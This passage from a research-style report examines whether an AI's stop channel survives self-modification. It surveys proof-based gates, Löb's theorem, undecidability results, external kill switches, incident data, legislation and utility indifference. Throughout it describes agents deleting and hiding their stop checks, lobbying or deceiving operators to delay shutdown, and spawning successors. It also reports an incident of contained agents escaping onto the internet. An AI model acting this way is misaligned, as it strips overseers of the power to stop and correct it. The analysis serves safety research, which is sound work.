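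Scrivens' other condition is that the system goes on accepting good changes forever. It is hard for a gate that judges changes by their outward features to meet both conditions. Making the gate stricter lets through fewer harmful changes, but it also rejects more good ones where the two look alike. Suppose a gate judges a million proposed changes, and its chances of wrongly accepting a harmful one add up to 1. If the scores of good and harmful changes differ by one standard deviation on average, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 good changes. A gate that required proof would accept 500,000 if it could prove half of the good changes safe, and the comparison depends on that assumption. The result for an endless series of changes has an exception, for risks that shrink very slowly, but the limit for a finite number of changes has none.

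### Accepting a change only with a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

1. The program has a solver, which acts in the world, and a searcher, which looks for proofs.
2. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that counts computing time as a cost.
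3. The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs. It can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, none of which can add a line that doesn't follow from the axioms.
4. When the searcher has proved that running a rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is, the program runs the rewrite. This may replace everything, including the searcher.

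Leaving the program unchanged includes the option of continuing to search for a better rewrite, so the machine doesn't accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one. Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent. The proof covers all the consequences of a rewrite, including any further rewrites it leads to.

Very little in a Gödel machine is invariant. The machine may change its utility function if the new one scores better by the old one. It may delete its proof searcher if the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever. The only guarantee is that each rewrite was an improvement by the utility function in force when the machine made it.

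If a Gödel machine's axioms included the first section's figures for the job queue, the machine could prove that deleting the stop check is an improvement, and would then delete it. Requiring a proof protects a feature such as the stop check only if keeping it raises expected utility.

The gate can instead require a proof that the new version still obeys "stop". George Necula and Peter Lee developed the model for this, proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. Whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that it obeys the rules of the computer that will run it. That computer checks the proof with a small program of its own, so its owner doesn't have to trust the supplier. The check is mechanical, even when the proof is very hard to find.

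In self-modification, the agent itself supplies the rewrite and its proof, and it can't get a rewrite accepted with a faulty proof. It could still exploit a gap between the rule as written and what the operators meant. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls rewrites that come with a proof "proof-carrying updates" and counts the Gödel machine as a gate that requires such proofs.

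Gates of this kind reject good changes that have no proof. Schmidhuber accepts this and remarks that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. Moser and colleagues use a simple model, where a program scores 1 if it halts with the right output and 0 otherwise, to show that any fixed proof system misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list all the proofs in a formal system, but it can't list all the true improvements, because confirming that the old version scores 0 may require knowing that it runs forever.

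Today's self-improving systems mostly do without proofs. According to *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), they run each candidate version and use the results where proofs are unavailable. One of them, Gödel Agent, uses a language model to rewrite its own logic. Like the operators with the fifty sample jobs, these systems rely on test results.

Scrivens tried a small proof-based gate on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The gate accepts a change if it moves the network's parameters less than a distance $r = m/L$ from a setting already known to be safe. Here $m$ is the safety margin at that setting, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which behaviour can vary as the parameters move. The gate accepted 35% of the safe changes and, in theory, would accept no unsafe ones, but this guarantee rested on an estimate of $L$. Without estimates, a guarantee was possible only for changes to at most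 17,408 parameters, compared with 147,456 in the full experiment. Someone still has to supply a first setting known to be safe and define safety so that it includes the channel.

### Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

Suppose the agent accepts only rewrites that it can prove will preserve the channel, and it considers building a cleverer successor that will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would have little need of a successor. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, addresses how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The name refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author can't predict what a character cleverer than the author would do.

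The agent could try a general argument: the successor makes a change only if it has proved the change safe, and whatever it proves is true, so every change it makes is safe. A person would probably accept this, but the agent can't prove that whatever the successor proves is true, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let $T$ be a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ mean "$T$ proves $P$". Löb's theorem is

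$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true" only when it can prove $P$ anyway. The argument takes five steps:

1. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
2. Using Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves, construct a sentence $\psi$ that says "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $P$".
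3. If $\psi$ had a proof, $T$ could also prove that this proof exists. Combining the two, $T$ could prove $P$. $T$ can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box P$.
4. With the assumption in step 1, $T$ therefore proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow P$.
5. But that is what $\psi$ says, so $T$ has proved $\psi$. By step 3, it can then prove $P$.

Let $P$ be "this change is safe". To approve the successor by the general argument, the agent must prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every change that the successor might make. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for changes that it can prove safe itself, so it has to check them one at a time, which the general argument was supposed to avoid. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They met it when they tried to design agents that would approve building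 highly similar agents.

Adding the missing step as an axiom doesn't help. An axiom that everything $T$ proves is true gives a stronger system, $T'$, which can prove this about $T$ but not about itself. If the axiom also covers everything the enlarged system proves, then by Löb's theorem that system proves every sentence, including $0 = 1$. Limits on memory and time don't necessarily remove the obstacle either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with bounded resources.

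One partial remedy is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, build $T_2$ from $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons with $T_{1000}$ can trust a successor that reasons with $T_{999}$. The drawbacks are that the chain ends after 1,000 successors and that each successor can prove less than the one before.

Another remedy replaces proof with probability. Demski and colleagues build on an observation they credit to Armstrong, that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification.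 If success depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies score the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that plans everything in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. Their second theorem covers an agent that makes one decision at a time. It also assumes that the agent's separate decisions fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

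The theorems would also give a channel only limited protection. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer a change may still be indifferent to it, and an agent indifferent to its stop check has no reason to keep it. The assumption that only outward behaviour counts fails as soon as operators inspect the code and shut down any version that lacks the check.

### Whether a narrower property escapes

The Löbian obstacle appears when an agent has to move from "my successor has proved this" to "this is true". An agent that only checks whether a module is unchanged never makes that move. Suppose each version must contain the module that reads the stop file and a comparison program that controls all installations. The comparison program rejects any new version in which either component differs by even one byte. Because the comparison program is short, the agent can read it and prove what it accepts.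 The property that both components are unchanged then passes from version to version without weakening. It would survive even if a successor reasoned from contradictory axioms, as long as that successor couldn't bypass the comparison.

A gate that checks proofs in a fixed system $T$ lies between these two cases. Engineers can assume that $T$ is sound and conclude by ordinary induction that every version the gate accepts is safe. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because they are reasoning about $T$ from outside it. The agent, reasoning within $T$, can't reach the same conclusion, but it doesn't need to while the gate is fixed. The obstacle returns when the agent is allowed to replace the gate and has to decide whether to trust the new one.

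An unchanged module guarantees very little about the channel, because each of the four conditions from the previous section can fail even if the module stays the same. A rewrite could change the system's file permissions so that the module can no longer open the stop file. Or the new program could call the module as before but discard its output, so that messages arrive but have no effect.

Feedback can also lose its effect on a learning system in a subtler way. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats a self-modifying agent as a learner that can alter its own update rule and the layer that decides which self-edits to accept. Even if operators can still monitor the agent and give it feedback, that feedback may become "toothless" if the agent makes itself resistant to further updates. For example, an agent might store every correction but apply it only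 to the exact case that prompted it, and an inspector would still find the feedback channel open and in use.

Designers can strengthen the property to close these gaps. They might require that the main program call the module after every step and halt when the answer is "stop", and then also that no other program continue the work. Each addition makes the property guarantee more, but checking it requires more reasoning about what the code will do. The property operators would most like to check, that a given version will never escape correction, guarantees the most and requires the most reasoning.

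### What no algorithm can decide

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the conditions of Soares and colleagues to agents that act over many steps, and adds that an agent must not increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. It also considers the case where attackers may have altered the agent, so an inspector can assume nothing about its code. In that case, no program can always determine correctly, for every agent and environment, whether there is any chance that the agent will ever violate these conditions.

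The result depends on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program answers it correctly in every case. Suppose some program $H$ did. We could then write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own code and does the opposite of what $H$ predicts. If $H$ predicts that $D$ will finish, $D$ runs forever, and if $H$ predicts that $D$ will run forever, $D$ finishes at once. Either way $H$ is wrong about $D$, which contradicts the assumption that $H$ is always correct.

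The proof in the extended version of Nayebi's paper (2025) turns any program into an agent. The agent runs the program in the background and does nothing else unless the program finishes, in which case the agent takes a forbidden action, such as disabling its off-switch. The agent violates corrigibility if and only if the program finishes, so a checker that worked for every agent would solve the halting problem.

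For example, the background program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and finish when it finds one. Certifying that this agent will never touch its off-switch would require proving that no such number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742.

Nayebi extends the result to inspectors aided by oversight schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for automatic gates. Their proof uses a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it. Making the gate random doesn't help. Hiding the gate makes such a candidate harder for an agent to construct, but the candidate still exists. Their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because a human is not an algorithm that always halts.

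None of this rules out a proof about a particular agent, because the theorem shows only that no single method works for all agents. Similarly, no method can decide for every program whether it will finish, but a program that prints one word and ends obviously will. If the job-queue program is a twenty-line loop that reads the stop file after each job, a programmer can prove that it obeys. Nayebi also proposes a design that ranks obedience above the agent's task, and proves results about it.

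A checker can also return "don't know", and a gate that rejects every change it can't prove safe won't let a dangerous one through. Because the problem is undecidable, the gate will also reject some good changes, as happens with proof-carrying updates. An inspector with an accurate simulation can search for violations by running an agent for longer and longer and trying every possible course of events. The search will eventually find a violation if one is possible, but otherwise it may go on forever without confirming that none is.

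Nayebi lists three ways to live with the result: allow only agents simple enough to check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on incentives, detection and response. He thinks developers are unlikely to restrict their agents, and pursues the other two. Someone inspecting hacked agents may have to rely on those two. But the designers of a self-modifying system can decide which changes it may make. They could limit the parts that carry the channel to code simple enough for proofs, without restricting the rest.

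### Checking a fixed number of steps

The halting argument assumes no limit on how long the agent runs. If the inspector asks only whether the agent can violate corrigibility within $H$ steps, each simulated run ends after at most $H$ steps. Nayebi claims that a checker with access to random numbers can then decide the question efficiently while revealing only the verdict, so developers can keep the model's weights and their users' data secret.

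His test is weaker than this claim. He defines a safe agent as one whose chance of a violation within $H$ steps is exactly zero. The test runs the agent many times in simulation, adds random noise to protect privacy, and reports "safe" if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter. An agent that disabled its off-switch in one run out of ten would normally pass. The test reliably separates agents that never violate from agents that usually do. Detecting a violation rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs, as before. Even then, the result is statistical and applies only to the extent that the simulation resembles the world.

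A time limit defeats the candidate that runs the gate on itself. In the bounded version by Moser and colleagues, each candidate gets $T$ steps. A candidate that ran the whole gate inside itself would need more than $T$ steps, so it would score zero. Within a fixed time and a fixed number of proposals, a gate can find an improvement, as measured by the bounded test, whenever one exists.

These guarantees about single changes don't combine into a guarantee about a series of changes. Moser and colleagues show this with a sequence of programs. In the ten-task case, the first program solves all ten tasks but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve another at all. After five changes, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given unlimited time has fallen from ten to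 five. The gate's assessment of the test score was correct every time, and no deception was involved.

A channel can degrade in the same way if tests reward quick responses to common commands and end before a slow but careful shutdown would finish. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would expose the loss. They leave open how fast such losses can grow when the proposals adapt to the re-evaluation schedule.

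Operators could also require a version that has passed a check for $H$ steps to halt after those steps unless it passes a new check from the state it has reached. The inspector would then never need to look more than $H$ steps ahead. If each renewal had a 1 in 100,000 chance of error, the chance of any error over 1,000 renewals would be at most 1%. But a self-modifying agent could rewrite the code that makes it halt, so a mechanism the agent can't modify would have to enforce the limit.

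## Putting the channel where the agent cannot modify it

Operators can enforce a limit on an agent through a component that the agent cannot change, such as a switch on its power supply, a rule in its network, or a program on an account it can't write to. In the job-queue example, the operators would move the stop check from the agent's program to a separate supervisor program, which reads the stop file every second and ends the agent's process if it finds the word "stop". The agent could then rewrite its own program freely without deleting the check, whether through a careless edit or an attempt to make the program faster.

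Putting the channel in a component outside the agent makes the invariant easy to prove. We can write the system as a pair $(a, k)$, where $a$ is the agent and $k$ is the outside component. If every permitted change turns $(a, k)$ into some $(a', k)$, then any property that depends on $k$ alone still holds in every later version. The proof doesn't require reasoning about the agent's code, so neither Löb's theorem nor the halting problem is an obstacle.

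But few useful properties depend on $k$ alone. One that does is that the power goes off when the operators send "stop". If "stop" instead means that the agent should finish its current job and hand over its records, the property also depends on the agent, which has to do part of the work. An outside component therefore protects only the commands it can carry out without the agent's cooperation, such as cutting the power, closing a connection, withdrawing a password or restoring an older version. It can also record what the agent sends and receives, but it can't make the agent understand an instruction to work differently.

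Putting the channel out of the agent's reach is often enough for limited systems. Koen Holtman gives the example of a self-driving car in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020). The car's designers build in a physical off-switch and make sure that none of its actuators, the parts through which it acts on the world, can damage the switch or stop people from using it. A car has few actuators, so an engineer can check each one. Some agents can create new actuators or take control of existing ones without limit, which makes a complete check impossible. Holtman thinks the problem becomes hard for such agents, and he includes any sufficiently advanced general-purpose agent with an internet connection among them.

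### Reach, copies and people

The car's switch is reliable because the car can't reach it, keep driving in another body, or influence the people who press or maintain the switch. Each of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

The software around the model determines what an AI agent can reach. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that a language model by itself only produces output. When asked to send an email, it outputs a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the account executes that request. That program is conventional software, which operators can stop by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. Perez concludes that a stop has to rest on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or circumvent, because instructions and training can't enforce it reliably. For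 a self-modifying agent, his argument holds only for programs that the agent can't edit. Some coding agents can edit part of the software that executes their requests, and a stop placed in that part is no safer than one inside the agent.

A switch also stops only the machine it is wired to. Suppose the agent has launched a successor on a rented server. The operators can cut power to the original machine, but the successor will continue the work. They have lost the channel to the system that matters, even though the switch still works.

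Holtman's simulation of a car factory shows how the condition about people can fail. In each time step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. People gradually turn against petrol cars and eventually press a button, after which each new petrol car counts as −2. The agent can't touch the button, and it switches to electric cars as soon as people press it. But it can build nine petrol cars in a step and spend the remaining capacity on lobbying to delay the button press.

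A lobbying step earns 18 instead of 20, a loss of 2. Each extra step of petrol production earns 10 more than a step of electric production. If we ignore discounting and the rounding of time to whole steps, lobbying increases the agent's total earnings whenever it takes fewer than five lobbying steps to delay the decision by one step. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6. In the simulation, the agent lobbied at every level of influence above zero that Holtman tried. When each lobbying step delayed the decision by 1.5 steps or more, nobody pressed the button during the factory's 25-step lifetime.

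In the same way, an agent could influence the staff who maintain an outside component, since they have the authority to remove the component and may take the agent's advice on whether to do so.

### What engineers do in chemical plants

Process plants have had safety components of this kind for decades. Perez describes several layers of protection in these plants, from an operator who responds to an alarm to relief valves and physical containment. One layer, the safety instrumented system, automatically operates shutdown valves if a sensor reading passes a set limit, bringing the plant to a state its designers have specified as safe. Engineers commonly build the system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state.

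In the fail-safe arrangement, a cut wire stops the machine, whereas a cut wire to an ordinary stop button leaves nobody able to stop it. Designers could do the same for an AI agent by having the outside component cut the agent's power if no signed "continue" message has arrived for, say, an hour. If an update accidentally broke the connection, the agent would halt and the operators would soon find out. The drawback is that the agent also halts when the operators' own network fails. Staff who are tired of being woken at night may write a script that sends "continue" automatically, and then the signal no longer shows that a person is paying attention.

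The signature matters too. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

A component can be outside one system and still within reach of another. The safety layer in a modern plant runs on software, and in 2017 investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered the malware, later named Triton, only because it accidentally shut the plant down. People wrote Triton, but the weakness it used doesn't depend on who the attacker is. If operators can update a safety component over a network, others may be able to reach it the same way. A fixed circuit is much harder to tamper with, but operators can't correct its faults remotely.

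Cutting the power to a running chemical reactor can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so staff have to shut the plant down in a set order. Machinery standards distinguish between removing power immediately and making a controlled stop before removing it. An outside component can impose an immediate stop on an AI agent without the agent's help, but a controlled stop often needs that help. If the agent is halfway through moving a customer database, for example, somebody has to know which records it has already moved, and often only the agent does.

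Designers can combine the two by telling the agent to wind down and cutting the power if it hasn't finished within ten minutes. The stop then depends only on the outside component, although an orderly stop still depends on the agent. This doesn't guarantee the shutdown Carey and Everitt had in mind, in which the agent hands back control responsibly, but operators can still stop the agent however it has been rewritten.

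### How far present deployments meet the conditions

A model that runs only on its developer's servers comes closest to the car. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages up to 1 July. The withdrawal didn't depend on anything the models did, but it was very blunt because the company could only cut off all users at once.

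The developer's switch is not enough once other people have the weights. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, a provider's control over its own service doesn't automatically cover versions that others operate. US regulators faced a similar difficulty when they ordered companies to delete a model. According to Perez, outsiders can't readily confirm a deletion, because anyone with access can copy the weights quickly and further training can make a derivative hard to recognise. The orders therefore rely on the company's sworn statement. Self-modification makes this worse, because a system that keeps retraining itself routinely produces such derivatives.

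Systems linked to an agent also carry on after the agent is stopped. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and the business has to find out whether the other system has already made it. With twenty linked agents, the operators need a current list of what each one has handed to the others. If the agents can create new links, that list has to come from the network or another record they don't control.

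In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and got out of the environment built to contain them and onto the open internet. Of these, 700 compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident doesn't show how often ordinary deployments fail. But the designers had wrongly assumed that the agents were isolated. A shutdown control is also of little use to operators who don't know that the system causing the damage is theirs.

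Many organisations haven't checked whether they could stop an agent. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

An AI can affect the channel by writing its original code as well as by modifying it later. AI systems now write most of the new code at some companies, and that code can include the software meant to control AI. An agent may have no access to its supervisor program even though an earlier version of the same model wrote it. If one model writes both the agent and the supervisor, a single misunderstanding about what "stop" covers can end up in both. For the supervisor to be independent of the AI, people would have to control how it is developed as well as where it runs.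 They could keep it short, read every line, and require their own signatures on changes. That is manageable for a few hundred lines of code, but much harder for the operating system, network settings and deployment tools that the code depends on.

### What stopped harmful systems in practice

Perez also studied how people have stopped AI systems that were doing harm, using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Of its 1,480 incidents, he used 80 to develop his coding rules and coded the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident. He resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed before applying it to the whole set, and he excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

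In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Institutions stopped it in 209 of the other 241, for example when a developer withdrew a product or an agency suspended a permit. A technical cut-off built into the system stopped it in only 32.

The database lists things that went wrong, so it would seldom include a switch that prevented harm. The low share of technical stops is therefore poor evidence that such switches don't work. It better supports the conclusion that an institution usually has to end a harm once it becomes public.

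Each incident without a stop was also coded for whether one had been possible. In 340 cases, somebody could have used an existing stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but missing. Perez divided these into cases where the technology was available but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it, and cases where someone would first have had to build it.

| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
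|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

The Financial Express reported that, overall, the missing element was legal in four cases out of five. Agentic systems, which pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision, matter most here, and for them the missing element was usually technical. However, half of the 30 technical gaps concern vehicles, eight concern robots, and only six concern software agents.

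The figures are less certain than the size of the database suggests. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. When he re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. The degree of autonomy was among the less reliable classifications, and he had not planned the table's breakdown in advance. He also applied a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the total in the "authority missing" column.

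He classes only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting a stop. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. As he describes them, neither system had modified itself, so the record can't show how well outside controls hold up against self-modification.

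### Laws and official guidance

Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found a binding stop requirement in seven. Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law of 2020 and Vietnam's AI law. The other four provide for suspending a service or restricting its use.

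The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an outside channel. Providers of high-risk systems must enable a human overseer to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. According to a recital in the Act's non-binding preamble, the system should have constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The Act doesn't give any public authority the power to use this stop control.

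A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act does list "self-improvement" and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" among the possible sources of a loss of control. Companies that sign the code agree to withhold, restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves which risks are unacceptable. Perez describes no requirement in the code that a stop mechanism keep working after a system modifies itself.

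The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents in a blog post on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will replace the post, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly, CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. It also advises them to run agents only in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach, and to use a disconnected sandbox for particularly high-risk work, according to DIGIT. Gulf News says emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, because stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough.

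These measures don't depend on what the agent's code contains, so they would suit a self-modifying agent as well as any other. But the press accounts include no specific rule for self-modifying agents, and the advice isn't binding.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September 2026. According to the Financial Express, the order calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most advanced models, and for independent, continuing verification that the mechanisms work. Five days later, his office named four experts to advise the state. The order doesn't yet require any company to install a shutdown mechanism, and the Financial Express report doesn't mention self-modification. Continuing verification would matter more for a self-modifying system than for any other, because a mechanism that passed a test in January might not work on a version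 that replaced the tested one in March.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and by early October it had not become law. It would work as follows:

- It covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million.
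- These companies must maintain the technical capability to stop the model from running, end users' access to it and shut it down.
- After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order such measures and must then verify that the company has carried them out. A company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime.
- A company that violates an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations cost up to $2 million a day.

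The bill has no clause on self-modification or successors, but parts of it would apply to them. Its definition of a loss of control covers a system that pursues an unintended goal, and the examples include altering safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability would also continue after a system rewrites itself, because it falls on the company and applies whatever caused the failure. If the rewrite accidentally removed the capability, the company could avoid a violation by correcting the defect within 30 days of discovering it, but the bill sets no deadline for discovering it.

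The thresholds leave gaps for successors. A laboratory that used a powerful model only internally, and offered no AI system to others, would fall outside the initial definition even if that model were designing its own replacement. A successor that cost less than $100 million to develop might also fall outside the definition, because the bill doesn't specify whether the parent system's cost counts. The Secretary would have to update both definitions every year and could use those updates to close the gaps.

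## Why a goal-directed agent may remove the channel

Operators depend on code inside the agent to shut it down in an orderly way and to ensure that its successors obey "stop". An agent that can rewrite itself will reliably keep that code only if its goal gives it a reason to.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes what happens when an agent has no reason to keep the channel. Suppose designers build an agent that searches for ways to make paperclips, then add a function that suspends it when somebody presses a button. The goal doesn't mention the function. If the agent can edit its own code and understands that suspension means fewer paperclips, its ordinary search for ways to make more will identify deleting the function as one of them. The search may also find ways to hide the deletion, since operators who noticed it could restore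 the function.

The article traces the problem to a mismatch between the code and the goal. A program well suited to its goal has no reason to change itself. Adding the function makes the program less suited to its unchanged goal, so by that goal the function is a defect. Designers could instead change the goal to reward suspending when someone presses the button. An agent with that goal would have reason to keep the function, to write it if it were missing, and to build it into successors. But it is difficult to find such a goal that doesn't also give the agent a reason to control the button.

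### Reflective stability

An agent is reflectively stable with respect to a property if it chooses to keep that property whenever it modifies itself or builds a successor. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the example of an agent that values only paperclips. It will build only successors that share this value, because successors with other values would make fewer paperclips.

Reflective consistency is weaker than reflective stability because a reflectively consistent agent approves of successors like itself but may also approve of different ones. A satisficer, for example, accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level, such as 500 finished jobs. It would accept another satisficer as its successor, but also a maximiser that it expected to finish 900 jobs. Similarly, an agent willing to keep its stop check may be equally willing to remove it.

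A reflectively stable switch would survive every self-modification as long as the agent alone chose the changes, because each version it chose would obey the switch and choose its successors in the same way. But reflective stability preserves any goal the agent already has, including a bad one. According to Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an agent needs only a goal and a broad understanding of the world to have a reason to keep its preferences stable, but to succeed it must also know which rewrites would preserve them. A less capable agent could therefore destroy a switch by mistake, even if it had reason to keep it.

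### How much a shutdown has to be worth

Soares and colleagues study the button in a three-step model. The agent takes an action, $a_1$, then observes whether the operators press the button, then takes a second action, $a_2$. The first action can change the chance of a press, for example by deceiving the operators or blocking the button.

The simplest way to make the agent's goal depend on the button is to use the ordinary utility function $U_N$ if nobody presses it and the shutdown function $U_S$ if somebody does. Suppose $U_S$ gives the agent $c$ for shutting down and less for anything else. The agent then shuts down once somebody presses the button. The problem arises before anyone presses it, when the agent compares $c$ with what it would get by continuing to run.

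Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 units of utility if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent could instead give up 1 unit of utility to deceive the operators, which lowers the chance to 10%, or to provoke them, which raises it to 90%.

| First action | Worth without a press | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 50% | 5 + 0.5c |
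| Deceive the operators | 9 | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke the operators | 9 | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9c |

Deception beats the default if $c$ is less than 7.75, and provocation beats it if $c$ is more than 10.25. Between those values the agent leaves the button alone.

Soares and colleagues prove that such limits exist in general. Their first theorem concerns an action that costs the agent something and makes a press less likely. The agent prefers that action to the default whenever $c$ is below

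$$\zeta = v - \frac{p\,\chi}{\delta}$$

where $v$ is the action's worth without a press, $\chi$ is how much less that is than the default's worth, $p$ is the chance of no press under the default, and $\delta$ is the reduction in the chance of a press. In the example this is 9 − (0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.4 = 7.75. The second theorem gives the corresponding upper limit for actions that make a press more likely.

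The safe range for $c$ narrows as the agent loses less utility by manipulating its operators. If deceiving or provoking them reduced its utility by only 0.1, $c$ would have to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. Designers could set $c$ to exactly 10, which is safe in this example whatever the size of that loss. But the value of continuing to run changes over time. If the agent won a lottery that made its default action worth 30, it would resist a shutdown worth 10. If a setback reduced the default action's value to 2, the same shutdown would be worth seeking.

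### Making the agent indifferent

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong had already proposed a way to adjust the value of shutdown automatically. He imagines a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. An AI that planned to betray people would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to take that step, and a plan without it would be simpler.

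Armstrong sends the detonation signal through a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always lets it through. For each possible history up to that event, let $E_1$ be the futures in which the signal gets through and $E_0$ the futures in which it doesn't. If $u$ is the AI's original utility function and $\bar u(E)$ is the average utility over a set of futures, the new function $v$ equals $u$ everywhere except in $E_1$, where

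$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - \bar u(E_1) + \bar u(E_0)$$

The average of $v$ is now the same whether or not the signal gets through, so the AI's decisions before the event don't depend on the probability that the signal gets through. Designers can therefore make that probability nearly 1. They shouldn't make it exactly 1, because the AI might then have to divide zero by zero when calculating the average for futures where the signal fails.

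Designers can do this without understanding $u$ or giving the AI false beliefs. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) rejects making an AI believe that nobody will ever press its off-button, because a false belief in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. An indifferent AI believes the truth about the button but acts as if it believed shutdown was impossible.

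Soares and colleagues adapted the method to their model by adding a correction term to $U_S$:

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first part of the correction gives the agent the utility it would expect without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Each first action is then worth $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$, however likely a press is. In the example, the default is worth 10 and both manipulative actions are worth 9, so the agent takes the default. If the default's value rises to 30, the correction rises too.

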